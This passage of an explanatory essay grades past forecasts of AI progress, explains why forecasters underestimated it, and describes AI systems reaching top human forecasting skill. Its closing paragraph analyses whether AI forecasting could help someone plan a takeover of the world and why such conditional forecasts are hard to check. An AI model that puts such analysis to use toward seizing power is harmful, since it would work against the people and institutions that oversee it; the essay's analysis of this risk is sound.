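| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | Not yet |

The first five errors all go in the same direction and probably have a common cause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the faster trend. Averaging more people's forecasts would not have fixed this, just as averaging polls does not remove an error they share.

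A few people predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked AI 2027, their own scenario of a rapid rise to superintelligence. They found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Even this scenario underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

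Exponential growth makes errors of this kind serious. If a capability doubles every four months instead of every six, it will grow 64-fold in two years instead of 16-fold. A government that expected the slower rate could have its defenses ready too late. But it would also be a mistake to assume that a lead in capability immediately becomes a lead in output or power. In the last row of the table, forecasters underestimated what AI could do but were right that it would not yet transform the economy.

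### What AI can forecast

In the 1980s, Tetlock noticed that respected experts disagreed fundamentally about where the Cold War was heading (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). AI systems have since become excellent forecasters. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), by November 2026 specialized systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, such as who will win an election. General-purpose models were only about six months behind. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a startup founder's claim that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months.

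Someone planning to take over the world would need to predict what would happen if they took a particular action, whereas standard forecasting questions are about what will happen. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. They are harder to check because only one of the possible actions is ever taken. Researchers can still test them on frequent decisions, such as changes in interest rates, but nobody has a record of past attempts to take over the world with AI. The planner's opponents can also use AI forecasters, including to predict what the planner will do.
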